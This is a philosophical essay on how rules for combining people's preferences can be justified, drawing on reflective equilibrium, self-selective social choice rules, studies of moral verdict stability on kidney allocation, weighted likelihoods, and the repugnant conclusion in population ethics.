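The American philosopher Nelson Goodman defended a similar circularity in logic. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), he argued that a rule of deduction is justified if it agrees with the particular inferences we accept, and that a particular inference is justified if it agrees with the rules we accept. He admitted that this looks circular, but he called the circle a virtuous one. We change a rule if it leads to an inference we are unwilling to accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change. Once the two agree, he thought, neither needs further justification. He held that the same is true of induction, in which we reason from observed cases to unobserved ones.

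The circularity is acceptable because either the rule or the verdicts can be revised. A club member who initially favours plurality may reject it on learning that it picks the option that ten of the 19 members rank last. Later she may find that two of her own verdicts together make an option lose because it gained support, and drop one of them. John Rawls brought this method into ethics, applying it to people's considered judgments.

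Fitting a rule is only half of Goodman's procedure, because the researcher adjusts the rule to match the verdicts as well as possible but never revises the verdicts. A classifier can therefore assign a planner a rule that she would reject if she saw what else it implied. To use Goodman's defence, researchers would have to show each judge her fitted rule and the cases where it departs from her verdicts, then let her revise either one. They could then report how often judges changed their verdicts to fit the rule. If judges nearly always kept their verdicts, the rule would have little authority of its own. If they nearly always changed them, researchers would want to know whether the judges found the rule convincing or merely felt intimidated by it.

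Even complete agreement between a rule and people's verdicts may not justify the rule. Some gamblers believe that a coin is due to land heads after a run of tails. They may accept this both as a rule and in every particular case, so their rule and their inferences agree, but they are still wrong. They can discover their mistake by tossing the coin more times. It's much less clear how judges could discover that they were wrong if they all agreed, case by case and in general, that a minority should get nothing.

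### From what people do to what they should do

No description of how people judge implies, on its own, that anyone should follow them. Ambuehl and Bernheim call their study "positive" rather than normative, meaning that it describes the rules people use without recommending any. But in a footnote they suggest how the two might connect. Arguably, they write, policy makers in a representative democracy ought to defer to citizens' judgments about the right criteria for combining preferences. If so, findings about those judgments have important normative implications. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

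1. Citizens judge group outcomes by rule R.
2. Policy makers ought to use the criteria by which citizens judge.
3. Therefore policy makers ought to use rule R.

The argument is valid, but the experiments support only its first premise. The second is a moral principle about democracy, and verdicts about work tasks and charities provide no evidence for it. It is also a principle about authority, so an official may have to follow the public's criterion without believing it is the right one, just as a judge may have to apply a law she thinks mistaken.

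Most people would put limits on such deference. Carlsmith observes that slaveholders could have defended themselves by saying they did whatever seemed reasonable in each case, and a public that despised a minority could say the same about its verdicts. Researchers reduce this danger by hiding who the group's members are and what the options mean, as they did in Zurich. But an official who adopts the resulting rule will apply it to people whose identities everyone knows. Citizens might then reject outcomes that follow from their verdicts about strangers, and deference doesn't settle which of their judgments the official should follow.

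The principle also treats citizens as if they shared one criterion. About five in eight of the Zurich planners used a middle score above 1/2, and the others used something else. An official who wants to defer to people like them must first decide how to combine their criteria.

### Evidence or definition?

The right rule cannot be defined as the one that best fits people's verdicts. Such a definition would be another way to get from "is" to "ought", since the fit would need no further defence, but an argument from the debate over how AI systems could learn human values applies to it. Suppose someone defines a person's values as whatever she would conclude after long reflection under ideal conditions. We can already see how this might go badly, because social pressure might distort the discussion, or the strange surroundings might change her into someone she would now find appalling. If we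 can recognize such a result as a failure, we must be judging it by some standard other than the procedure, so the procedure does not define her values.

The same reasoning applies to a fitted rule. If tired judges mostly picked whichever option was listed first, the best-fitting rule would be "pick the first option", but that would not be a reason for groups to decide that way.

A defender could add a step in which the judges look for such failures and correct them before their verdicts count. This would deal with the failures they foresee, but they may miss some, and an outsider who spots one can repeat the argument against the amended procedure. It seems better to treat verdicts as evidence about which rule is right. An astronomer who fits an orbit to observations is not arguing in a circle, because the planet has a position whether or not she has observed it correctly. But the comparison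 raises the question of what verdicts could be evidence of.

### Why fit a curve at all?

Moral realists can answer the charge of circularity by treating intuitions as imperfect observations of moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks, although Carlsmith asks why anyone should expect intuitions to be a guide to those truths. Carlsmith's main question is why an anti-realist, who denies that there are such truths, should try to fit a curve to her intuitions. She could draw a jagged line through every one of them, or draw no line and do whatever seems reasonable each time. Scientists prefer simple curves because they expect them to be closer to the truth, but anti-realists think there is no truth here for a curve to be close to.

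One of his examples combines three claims. It is wrong to let a nearby child drown in order to save an expensive suit. It is permissible to buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child. The two cases do not differ in any morally significant way. Each claim is plausible, but they cannot all be true. A realist infers that at least one is false and tries to find out which. An anti-realist may wonder why she has to resolve the inconsistency.

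Carlsmith considers two common replies and finds both inadequate. The first is that some people want their values to be consistent. That would make consistency one desire to weigh against others, whereas in practice moral philosophers treat it as a strict requirement. The second is that people with incoherent preferences are vulnerable to money pumps, which are series of trades that leave them where they started but poorer. This reply is even weaker for a planner, who can give conflicting verdicts about strangers without losing money.

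His own view is that ethics is a very general form of deciding what to do. If that is right, groups have a reason to want a rule even if individuals don't. A person deciding alone can follow her intuition, but members of a group often have different intuitions about the same case, and the group must still do something, so it will combine their views somehow. Even leaving each decision to whoever is on duty is an aggregation rule, though probably a poor one. The group therefore has to choose between a rule it has examined and one it hasn't. An anti-realist can accept this without believing that any rule is objectively correct, but she still has to find a rule that the members can agree on.

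### Ten judges and three rules

Disagreement between judges leads to a regress. Suppose ten judges give verdicts on the same set of profiles. For each judge, a researcher ranks plurality (P), Borda (B) and antiplurality (N) by how many of that judge's verdicts each rule reproduces.

| Judges | Best fit | Second | Worst fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | P | B | N |
| 3 | P | N | B |
| 4 | B | N | P |
| 1 | N | B | P |

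This table is itself a profile, with rules in place of options. To get one rule for the whole panel, the researcher has to aggregate the table, and the obvious ways to do that are the same three rules.

| Method of combining the judges | P | B | N | Rule chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (most first places) | 5 | 4 | 1 | Plurality |
| Borda (most points) | 10 | 11 | 9 | Borda |
| Antiplurality (fewest last places) | 5 | 3 | 2 | Antiplurality |

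Each rule selects itself, so the fact that Borda wins by its own standard is no reason to prefer it to the other two. Having the judges vote on which method to use doesn't settle the choice either. If each judge prefers the method that leads to the rule that fits her better, she ranks the methods exactly as she ranks the rules, because each rule, used as a method, selects itself. The three-way split therefore recurs at this level and every higher one.

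Other familiar rules don't settle the matter neutrally either. With a middle score of s, plurality gets 5 points, Borda 4 + 3s and antiplurality 1 + 7s. Plurality wins if s is below 1/3, Borda if it is between 1/3 and 3/4, and antiplurality if it is above 3/4. The typical Zurich planner, with an s between 3/5 and 2/3, would choose Borda, but using her rule would assume an answer to the question the judges disagree about. There is also no Condorcet winner, because plurality ties with each of the others at five judges to five.

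Researchers can easily take this step without noticing. The usual way to fit a single rule is to pool all the verdicts and choose the rule that matches the most. Suppose three judges give 20 verdicts each. One rule matches 12, 12 and 6 of them, and another matches 10, 10 and 16. The first rule fits two of the three judges better, but pooling selects the second, which matches 36 verdicts to the first rule's 30. Pooling adds up matches across judges just as the utilitarian sum adds up utilities across people. It also gives more influence to judges who give more verdicts.

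The regress is not always a problem. If five judges had the ranking PBN, four PNB and one BPN, all three methods would choose plurality, so it wouldn't matter which one the researcher used. Ambuehl and Bernheim avoid the problem by fitting a separate rule to each planner and reporting how common each rule is. The problem arises only when someone has to turn that distribution into a decision.

Dietrich (2005), in *How to reach legitimate decisions when the procedure is controversial*, proposes that a group that disagrees about procedure should apply each person's preferred procedure and choose the option that results most often. Suppose each of the ten judges thinks her best-fitting rule is the right one. If two people rank the options ABC and three rank them CBA, plurality and Borda both pick C, so nine of the ten judges can accept C although they disagree about why. This is an advance, since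 many disputes about procedure make no difference to the case at hand. But if two people rank the options ABC and three rank them CAB, plurality picks C while Borda and antiplurality pick A, and the judges split five to five. The proposal also counts only each judge's favourite procedure, much as plurality counts only first places, so someone who objects to plurality because it ignores second choices could object to the proposal for the same reason.

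### Rules that choose themselves

A rule that rejects itself seems defective, so a minimum test might be whether a rule chooses itself. Koray (2000), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems*, made this test precise. People rank the available rules by the options those rules would give them, and a rule is *self-selective* if it chooses itself when applied to those rankings. People are indifferent between rules that give the same option, and a rule passes if it chooses itself under at least one way of breaking such ties.

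In the club of 19, plurality gives A, Condorcet gives B and Borda gives C. A member who ranks the options ABC therefore ranks the rules in the order plurality, Condorcet, Borda. Because each rule picks a different option, the profile of rankings over the rules is a copy of the profile over the options, and each rule selects itself. Koray and Slinko (2006), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, give another example with 19 voters, in which plurality, Borda, Condorcet and a run-off rule each pick a different option and therefore select themselves.

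The result can change when there are fewer rivals. Suppose the club has to choose only between Borda and Condorcet. Ten of the 19 members prefer B to C, so they prefer Condorcet. With two candidates, Borda's rule is a simple majority vote, so it chooses Condorcet over itself. Koray considered rules that treat all options alike and pick any option everyone ranks first. He proved that the only such rules that choose themselves in every profile and against every finite set of rivals are dictatorships.

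Koray and Slinko's version of the proof shows that the difficulty arises because a rule that chooses itself must satisfy a form of independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that removing losing options never changes the winner. When a rule picks option x, we can take any smaller set of options that includes x and, for each other option in it, add a rival rule that picks that option. People then rank the rules the same way they rank the options in the smaller set, so the original rule can choose itself only if it also picks x from that set. The rest of the proof is similar to that of Arrow's theorem.

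Majority voting fails because of cycles. Whenever a rule picks an option in a cycle, a majority prefers some other option and will vote for any rival rule that picks that other option.

A dictatorship passes the test because the dictator ranks the rules by what they give her, and her own rule always gives her what she wants most. Passing the test is therefore not a reason to favor a rule.

Koray and Slinko consider the original test too strong, because a rule must choose itself even when the rivals include ridiculous rules. They therefore also tested rules when every candidate is efficient, meaning that it never picks an option that everyone ranks below another. With three or more voters, Borda and plurality still fail this weaker test. The only rules that pass are dictatorships and rules that discard the options efficiency rules out, then pick whichever remaining option a particular voter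 likes least. Koray and Slinko point out that the second kind gives nobody an unfair advantage, but it would be a strange way to make group decisions.

The test also assumes that people care only about outcomes. Koray and Slinko acknowledge that a voter might object to dictatorship on ethical grounds even if she would benefit from it. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (Berker, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that voters in real elections often prefer the rules that help their favourite candidate. If a group's members vote on its rule, they may therefore just repeat their original dispute. Impartial judges avoid that problem but can still disagree, as the panel of ten illustrates.

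### Picking the most consistent rule

Berker and colleagues propose a way to choose a rule without asking anyone which rule is best. Their method splits the voters at random into two groups, applies each candidate rule to both, and measures how far the two results differ. It then picks the rule f that minimizes the expected disagreement,

E[d(f(P₁), f(P₂))],

where P₁ and P₂ are the profiles of the two groups. The distance d counts the pairs of options that the two results rank in opposite orders, and adds half a point for each pair that either result leaves tied.

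For example, suppose two voters rank the options ABC, two rank them ACB and two rank them BCA. Nobody ranks C first, so however the voters are split into two groups, plurality never places C above A or B in either group. C ties with one of them only when all the voters who rank that option first are in the other group. Each option has two last places overall. If A has more last places than B in one group, it must have fewer in the other, so under antiplurality the two groups always rank a pair in opposite orders or tie it. The expected disagreement is at most 1.31 pairs for plurality and at least 1.5 for antiplurality, so the method selects plurality. A researcher could apply the same method to a panel of judges by splitting the panel and checking which way of combining their rankings gives the most similar results in the two groups.

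Stability is valuable when the votes are noisy estimates of a single fact. In simulations where a true ranking existed, the rule that was statistically best at recovering it also gave the most consistent results. In 21 of 25 American city elections, at least one rule gave the same ranking in both groups every time, but that rule varied between elections. Berker and colleagues take this to confirm that different settings call for different rules.

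Consistency is less convincing as a test of fairness. A rule that always returns the same ranking, whatever the voters want, is consistent. Berker and colleagues exclude such rules by requiring candidate rules to treat all options and all voters alike, which is a separate principle from consistency. The test also penalizes rules that protect the worst-off. Berker and colleagues applied it to reviewers' scores for 119 proposals to use a telescope. Disagreement between the two groups, as a share of the maximum possible, was 0.364 for the arithmetic mean, 0.369 for the geometric mean and 0.444 for the minimum. The minimum did worst because it depends on one person's score, and that person can be in only one of the two groups. For telescope proposals this is a good reason to avoid the minimum, since one harsh reviewer may just be wrong. But if the numbers show how much each resident would gain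 from a new road, and one resident would lose his home, a judge may want a rule that gives different answers with and without him.

The method also takes the rankings as given, although voters who knew how the group would pick its rule might change their rankings to influence the choice. The most consistent scoring rule can be very hard to compute, so Berker and colleagues estimate the disagreement from a sample of random splits.

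They also prove that something like Arrow's problem reappears at this level. They consider three properties that a method for picking rules might have:

- If every voter's ranking is turned upside down, the method replaces the scoring rule it picked with its mirror image, so that plurality becomes antiplurality and Borda stays the same.
- If the order below first place carries no information, the method picks plurality.
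- If the method picks the same rule for two separate groups, it also picks that rule when they combine.

No method that treats voters equally has all three properties, and theirs lacks the last. They argue that this property matters less for a method of picking rules than the corresponding property does for a voting rule, since a rule that suits two groups separately may not suit the combined group. That is reasonable, but it is again a judgment about which principle to give up.

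### Where the regress stops

So someone eventually has to choose a rule without deriving the choice from a further rule. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that this is a moral decision and that designers should treat it as one. In their view, disputed moral questions remain even if AI systems follow the combined preferences of many people, which some researchers hope will avoid them. Somebody still has to decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them, and the moral questions are often harder to see in those decisions.

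They illustrate the last of these decisions with a program that must decide whether to remove a famous war photograph of a naked, injured child from a social media site. Removing the picture respects the child's dignity but suppresses a historical document. Keeping it fails to respect the child's dignity, but avoids suppressing the document and favours public access to a picture in the public domain. If the program counts the considerations in favour of each option, keeping the picture wins by two to one. If any serious objection rules an option out, neither option is permissible. The considerations are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on how the program combines them.

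Researchers make choices of this kind when they design experiments on verdicts, before anyone fits a rule. The planners in Zurich saw unnamed workers, so their choices could not show whether some people should have more say than others. Baum and Slavkovik doubt that equal treatment is always right. A group might let someone choose first on her birthday, and some questions may be for one person alone to decide, such as what her own phone should hide from her. Researchers who want evidence about these exceptions have to tell the judges who the people are, but then the judges' prejudices can affect their verdicts.

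Verdicts can still inform the final choice. When there is no consensus on moral principles, Baum and Slavkovik recommend procedures with explicit assumptions that are open to scrutiny and revision. For the panel of ten, the researcher could publish all three results, explain why she used one method to combine the judges, and show the judges what each rule would do in the cases where they disagree. Some of them might then change their verdicts or their minds about the rules, as Goodman's method allows. If the split remained, people could still challenge the researcher's choice, which they would not see if she reported only that "Borda fits best".

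## Which verdicts to hold fixed

When a rule conflicts with a verdict, a person has to change or drop one of them, and Goodman's procedure doesn't determine which. Rawls, who brought that procedure into ethics, named its goal *reflective equilibrium*, the state in which a person's principles fit all the verdicts she keeps. In *narrow* reflective equilibrium, she considers only principles close to her existing views. In *wide* reflective equilibrium, she also weighs rival theories and the arguments for them, so her views may change a great deal.

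The result can depend on which verdicts a judge refuses to withdraw. In an earlier example, one verdict required a middle score of at most 0.6 and another required at least 0.8. She can adopt Borda's rule if she keeps the first verdict, but not if she keeps the second.

### Considered judgments

Rawls himself relied on *considered judgments*, which people make under conditions that favour judging well. *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (Rawls 1951) sets seven such conditions. The table applies them to the planners' choices in Zurich.

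| Condition | Zurich planners |
|---|---|
| The judge will not suffer for her verdict | Met |
| She does not stand to gain from it | Met |
| The conflict of interests is real, and preferably familiar and not too difficult | Partly met, since one planner in four had a real group |
| She has looked into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a chance to state their side | Mostly not met, since planners saw only rankings |
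| She feels certain | Unclear |
| Competent judges give the same verdict on similar cases, at different times | Met in only a few profiles |
| She did not reach it by consciously applying ethical principles | Probably met, since few planners knew any voting theory |

Most of these conditions exclude common sources of error, such as fear, bias and ignorance. The ban on applying principles instead excludes verdicts that can't test a rule because they were derived from it. For example, if a judge calculates Borda scores and announces the winner, her verdict is bound to agree with Borda's rule.

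Twenty years later, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls set aside judgments that people make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain. He described the firmest of the rest as "provisional fixed points" that any theory of justice should fit. His examples were the convictions that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. They are provisional because a good enough argument could in principle overturn them. *Defence of Utilitarianism in Early Rawls* finds that his work of the 1950s had already moved from treating some beliefs as foundations towards seeking coherence among all of them.

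This policy matches how we choose judges in ordinary life, but it can discard most of the useful evidence. More than three-quarters of the planners agreed on only two of the eleven Zurich profiles that measure the middle score. Both verdicts imply a middle score above 1/3, so they rule out plurality but not Borda or antiplurality, which give different weight to compromise. Rawls himself was much less sure about the right distribution of wealth and authority than about religious intolerance, and most disputes about aggregation are closer to the question of distribution.

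The policy also gives theorists freedom to choose which verdicts to drop. Suppose 55 of 100 judges choose a compromise and 45 choose the majority's favourite. If 25 of the 55 answered within five seconds, but only five of the 45 did, a researcher who drops hasty verdicts will report that the majority's favourite won 40 to 30. A colleague who prefers the compromise could instead drop the slowest verdicts, arguing that slow judges lacked the certainty Rawls required. Both filters sound reasonable, and each researcher can choose one after seeing the answers.

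Rawls anticipated part of this problem. He defined competent judges by their intelligence, knowledge, open-mindedness and sympathy, not by their verdicts, because otherwise their agreement with a principle would prove nothing. But he admitted these tests are vague. Alican (2017), in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, argues that from the beginning Rawls reached more doctrinaire results than his method should have allowed. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought the method only reshuffles prejudices. Researchers can reduce their freedom to pick and choose verdicts by announcing their filter before collecting any, but this doesn't remove a prejudice that all the judges share.

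### Keeping principles and giving up cases

Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher, thinks verdicts on cases deserve much less trust than Rawls gave them. In *Sidgwick and Reflective Equilibrium* (1974), he suggested that many of them come from discarded religions or from customs that suited past circumstances. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), he drew on experiments by Joshua Greene, who studies moral judgment using brain scans and surveys. In one of Greene's dilemmas, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people say it would be wrong to push him. About twice as many people approve of using a switch to drop him through a trapdoor as approve of pushing him, although he dies and the five survive either way.

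Greene and Singer use such findings to make *debunking arguments*, which try to discredit a belief by explaining its cause:

1. People condemn the push largely because it involves using physical force on someone up close.
2. Whether the killer uses his own muscles has no moral importance.
3. Therefore the condemnation is poor evidence that the act is wrong.

Greene compares gut reactions to a camera's automatic settings, which work well for ordinary pictures but badly in unusual conditions. For unfamiliar problems, he recommends explicit reasoning. In aggregation, this would mean holding fixed a principle such as "everyone's welfare counts equally" and accepting whatever follows from it in particular cases. One advantage is that the layout of a table can distort a verdict but not a principle.

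But the second step of the debunking argument is itself a moral judgment, as the philosopher Selim Berker argued in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009). An experiment can show that physical force affects people's verdicts, but not whether it should. Principles seem to need intuitive support too. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, an article on the psychology of utilitarian thinking, says that philosophical theories plausibly draw on moral intuitions that people have before any theory. Such intuitions probably also help explain why some people find a theory attractive and others reject it.

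Singer replies that some intuitions are more rational than others. He doubts that evolution or culture explains away our belief that five deaths are worse than one. Even if he is right, this belief doesn't determine which rule to use, because five deaths are worse than one under the sum, the Nash product of positive utilities and every power mean between the minimum and the maximum. Stronger principles tend to conflict, as Arrow's conditions do, so someone who resolves to keep them all still has to give one up.

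### Repetition and reframing

A judge might instead keep the verdicts that she would give again. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people give the same verdict again. Members of the public chose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled to make the pairs harder to recognize.

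The larger of the two studies analysed data from 52 people and showed each repeated pair twice per session. A person's *stability* on a pair is the share of her answers that favoured the patient she chose more often, so it can't fall below 50%.

| Pair | How the answers split | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| Three easy pairs | At least 99% to 1% | 99.0% to 99.6% |
| Contested pair 1 | 63% to 37% | 85.8% |
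| Contested pair 2 | 53% to 47% | 86.4% |
| Contested pair 3 | 72% to 28% | 87.9% |

In the most evenly divided pair, one patient had an elderly dependent and would gain 10 years of life. The other would gain 20 years and could work longer hours afterwards, but had no dependents and had spent less time on the waiting list.

A stability of 86% is well above chance, since someone who answered at random 20 times would score about 59% on average. But a single answer is less dependable than that figure suggests. If a person picks her usual patient 86% of the time, two of her answers to the same pair will differ about 24% of the time. Only five of the 52 participants never changed an answer on a repeated pair.

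Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people changed their answers. In the most evenly divided pair, answers that departed from a person's usual choice took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the others. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature. People changed their answers more often when the two patients had similar total scores under those weights. These close calls also provide the most information about the weights, so a researcher who keeps only stable verdicts will tend to lose them.

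The policy also assumes that a change of answer is a mistake. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, they changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Models fitted to each session showed that many of the more consistent people relied on fewer features over time. They may have become tired and begun to take short cuts, in which case a researcher should prefer their early verdicts, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the researcher should prefer their late ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone rarely reveal which explanation is correct, so researchers also need to ask people for their reasons.

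Knobe (2026) describes another possibility. Someone who has to choose between two answers may feel drawn to both, and her choice hides the conflict. Her answers could then change even though she holds a stable view that the case is finely balanced. Knobe has also found that intuitions can be more robust than researchers expect. In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable*, he writes that he would have wrongly predicted a large effect in every experiment he reviewed. He was looking at differences between demographic groups and between situations, so individuals could still waver over close calls.

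Reframing is a stricter test than repetition, but its results are harder to interpret. People who divide fruit differently depending on whether the numbers describe needs or tastes may be responding to a real moral difference. Planners who change their choice because an unpopular option has been dropped from the rankings may be responding to the loss of information about how strongly people feel. But showing the same numbers in a chart shouldn't change what is fair. We can call a change of verdict a framing error only after deciding that the two versions describe the same case, and that can require a moral judgment. A stable verdict can also be wrong, since a prejudiced person may give the same answer every time.

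### Judges with no stake

Another policy is to trust only the verdicts of people who have nothing to gain. This removes the main problem with relying on approval from the people a rule affects, which is that self-interest can look like a judgment of fairness. The policy is also easy to apply, because researchers can check whether someone has a stake without looking at their verdict.

The policy cannot ensure that the judges know enough. Rawls wanted a competent judge to understand the interests in conflict, preferably from her own experience, and otherwise by imagining what they mean to the people who have them. A healthy volunteer has no stake in who gets a kidney, but may have little idea what another year of dialysis is like. A former patient knows, but may sympathize too much with people like herself. Rawls's requirement that everyone concerned can state their side partly solves this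 problem, since patients can explain what they stand to lose without deciding the case.

Having no stake in the outcome also doesn't make people consistent. Participants in the kidney studies did not stand to receive a kidney, but they still wavered over the contested pairs. Some questions, such as how many people should exist and how well they should live, have no disinterested judges.

### Weighting every verdict

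These policies all sort verdicts into those that count and those that don't. Instead, one could hold no verdict fixed and give each a weight that reflects how likely it is to be wrong. Let ε_k be the probability that verdict k is wrong. If every case has two options and errors are independent, the likelihood of a rule f is

L(f) = Π (1 − ε_k) over the verdicts that f matches × Π ε_k over the verdicts that f misses.

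The Zurich classifier worked in a similar way but gave each planner a single error rate, whereas here every verdict has its own. When f matches a verdict that a rival rule misses, the logarithm of f's likelihood rises, relative to its rival's, by

ln((1 − ε_k)/ε_k).

A verdict's weight is the natural log of the odds that it is correct. A verdict with an error rate of 1% has a weight of about 4.6, and one with an error rate of 14% has a weight of about 1.8. These are roughly the rates at which Boerstler and colleagues found that people changed their verdicts on easy and contested pairs, respectively. They are only illustrative, because a stable verdict can still be wrong.

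Suppose a judge compares options for two people. She is sure the group shouldn't leave one of them with almost nothing, but hesitates over three other cases.

| Her verdict | Error rate | Sum | Minimum rule | Nash product (from zero) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 50) over (1, 101) | 1% | Misses | Matches | Matches |
| (40, 70) over (45, 50) | 14% | Matches | Misses | Matches |
| (30, 90) over (35, 40) | 14% | Matches | Misses | Matches |
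| (60, 80) over (62, 65) | 14% | Matches | Misses | Matches |
| Likelihood | | 0.0064 | 0.0027 | 0.63 |

If the sum and the minimum rule are the only candidates, the three hesitant verdicts together outweigh the firm one by 5.4 to 4.6, which makes the sum 2.3 times as likely as the minimum rule. Two hesitant verdicts would not have outweighed the firm one.

However, the Nash product matches all four verdicts and is 99 times as likely as the sum. The judge didn't have to give up her firm verdict, which conflicted with the other three only because the list of candidate rules was too short. A researcher should look for a rule that fits a firm verdict before letting weaker ones override it.

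Holding a verdict fixed means setting its error rate to zero, which gives it infinite weight. If no candidate rule matches both of two fixed verdicts, every rule has a likelihood of zero, and the method cannot choose among the rules. Any positive error rate avoids this problem.

The weakness of this policy is that nobody knows the error rates. If the firm verdict in the example had an error rate of 0.4% instead of 1%, the minimum rule would beat the sum. A researcher would need hundreds of repeated answers to tell these rates apart, and even then she would learn only how consistent the judge is. A theorist who sets the rates by her own sense of what is obvious has as much freedom as one who chooses which judgments to call considered.

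Whether verdicts err independently can matter even more. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a single bias, such as a habit of looking only at the largest number, makes all three hesitant verdicts wrong together. Those verdicts then favour the sum by about 11 to 1 instead of 232 to 1, while the firm verdict favours the minimum rule by 99 to 1. Adding more hesitant verdicts that share this possible bias can never raise the odds for the sum above 19 to 1, even if they all agree, so ten of them may deserve less weight than one firm verdict that doesn't share it.

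### The repugnant conclusion

Population ethics is a good test of these policies, because philosophers have argued for decades over whether to hold one of its verdicts fixed. Suppose that in one possible world ten billion people each have a welfare of 100, and in another two trillion people each have a welfare of 1. The second world has twice the total welfare, so it ranks higher under the utilitarian sum, although everyone's life there is barely worth living. Derek Parfit named this implication the *repugnant conclusion* in 1984. Many philosophers have held that any acceptable theory must avoid it.

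Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021), in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, reject that requirement. The 29 signatories agree, though for different reasons, that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the conclusion. They do not endorse the conclusion or deny that avoiding it might be an advantage.

One reason is that the verdict conflicts with principles that seem at least as hard to reject. The philosopher Michael Huemer gave a short argument of this kind, which the following small worlds illustrate.

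| World | People | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| A+ | 10 at 101 and 990 at 1 | 2,000 | 2 |
| Z | 1,000 at 3 | 3,000 | 3 |

A+ seems better than A, because the original ten people are better off and the others have lives worth living. Z seems better than A+, because it has the same number of people, a higher total and no inequality. If "better than" is transitive, Z is better than A. With larger numbers, the same steps lead to the repugnant conclusion.

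Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, note that formal proofs show that the repugnant conclusion can't be avoided without giving up some such principle. *One more axiological impossibility theorem* (2009) observes that the earlier impossibility results in this field all include a condition that excludes the repugnant conclusion, so dropping that condition would avoid all of them. This makes the verdict against the repugnant conclusion a natural candidate for rejection, but it doesn't show that the verdict is false, since rejecting one of the other principles in each proof would also avoid the results.

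Zuber and colleagues also list reasons to distrust the intuition. People have little grasp of very large numbers, and they may fail to see that many small benefits can add up to a large one. In a survey by William Desvousges and colleagues, respondents said they would pay an average of about $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. People may also picture themselves in the worlds they are comparing, which gives them a selfish reason to prefer the one with better lives. Or they may imagine a life "barely worth living" as a bad one.

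Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, replies that we don't need to be able to picture a trillion people to understand the claim that *no* number of drab lives would be better than many excellent ones, and that most of us believe this claim. He defends a *lexical* view, on which each additional life worth living adds value, with no upper limit on the total, but no number of drab lives is as good as a large enough number of excellent ones.

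The usual objection to Parfit's view is that one can move from excellent lives to drab ones in tiny steps, each of which makes the population larger and everyone slightly worse off. If each step is an improvement, so is the whole series. Parfit answers that very different goods are often only roughly comparable. A doctor's life might be no better than a fairly successful writer's and no worse than a slightly more successful writer's, even though the second writer's life is better than the first's. Similarly, a larger population with slightly worse lives might be neither better nor worse than a smaller one, so the series need not end in a better world.

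Parfit acknowledges that real numbers cannot represent lexical superiority of this kind. The sum, the Nash product and the power means all assign each outcome a real number. A researcher who holds Parfit's verdict fixed, and agrees that good lives add value without limit, therefore has to look for a different kind of rule.

The policies above have different implications for the verdict. It fails Rawls's 1951 conditions, because the case is hypothetical, nobody meets it in ordinary life, and competent judges disagree about it. Someone who trusts principles over cases will probably abandon it, unless she doubts one of the principles in Huemer's argument. Many people would repeat the verdict whenever they compared the two worlds directly, but some would reverse it if they made the comparison in small steps. A disinterested judge is hard to find if everyone pictures herself in one of the worlds.

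The public's verdicts do not settle the matter either. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants. People preferred populations with higher total happiness and those with higher average happiness. Prompting them to reflect strengthened their preference for the higher total. This gives some support to the view that the intuition against the repugnant conclusion weakens under scrutiny, although people can also reason themselves into mistakes.

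Weighting verdicts avoids an all-or-nothing choice, but the weights must be consistent with one another. In *Confidence in the premises of the Repugnant Conclusion*, a small survey of readers of an online forum, the median reader gave a probability of 85.5% to the principle that makes A+ better than A. The figure serves here only as an example, since fourteen self-selected answers are not evidence about ethics. Suppose someone gives that probability to each of Huemer's three premises. The chance that at least one is false is then at most 43.5%, so she must give the repugnant conclusion a probability of at least 56.5%. If she is also 90% sure that the conclusion is false, she has to lower her confidence in either that verdict or the premises.

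This seems the most reasonable way to treat the verdict. The doubts that Zuber and colleagues raise are good reasons not to reject a theory on this verdict alone, but the verdict still carries some weight. Parfit moved toward this position. Zuber and colleagues recount that he later called it a mistake to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions are implausible.

### Verdicts that pass every test

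Some verdicts stay fixed under all these policies. The clearest is that a group shouldn't choose an option that every member ranks below another available option. Competent judges agree about this in ordinary cases, and it is also one of Arrow's conditions, so it counts as both a principle and a verdict. People with a stake have no reason to object, since they all prefer the alternative. People also seem to judge similar cases consistently. In one easy pair from the kidney experiments, where one patient did better on four of the five features and equally well on the fifth, average stability was 99.6%.

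Even this verdict has exceptions. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that following unanimous preferences can conflict with letting each person decide private matters for herself, if people have preferences about each other's private lives. But when the members' preferences concern only what happens to themselves, this verdict is about as secure as a verdict on a group outcome can be.

Such verdicts rarely help to choose between serious candidates, because people don't usually take a rule seriously unless it matches those verdicts. All 22 rules that Ambuehl and Bernheim tested avoid options that everyone ranks below another. In the likelihood above, a verdict that two rules both match multiplies their likelihoods by the same number, so the ratio between them doesn't change, even if the verdict's error rate is zero.

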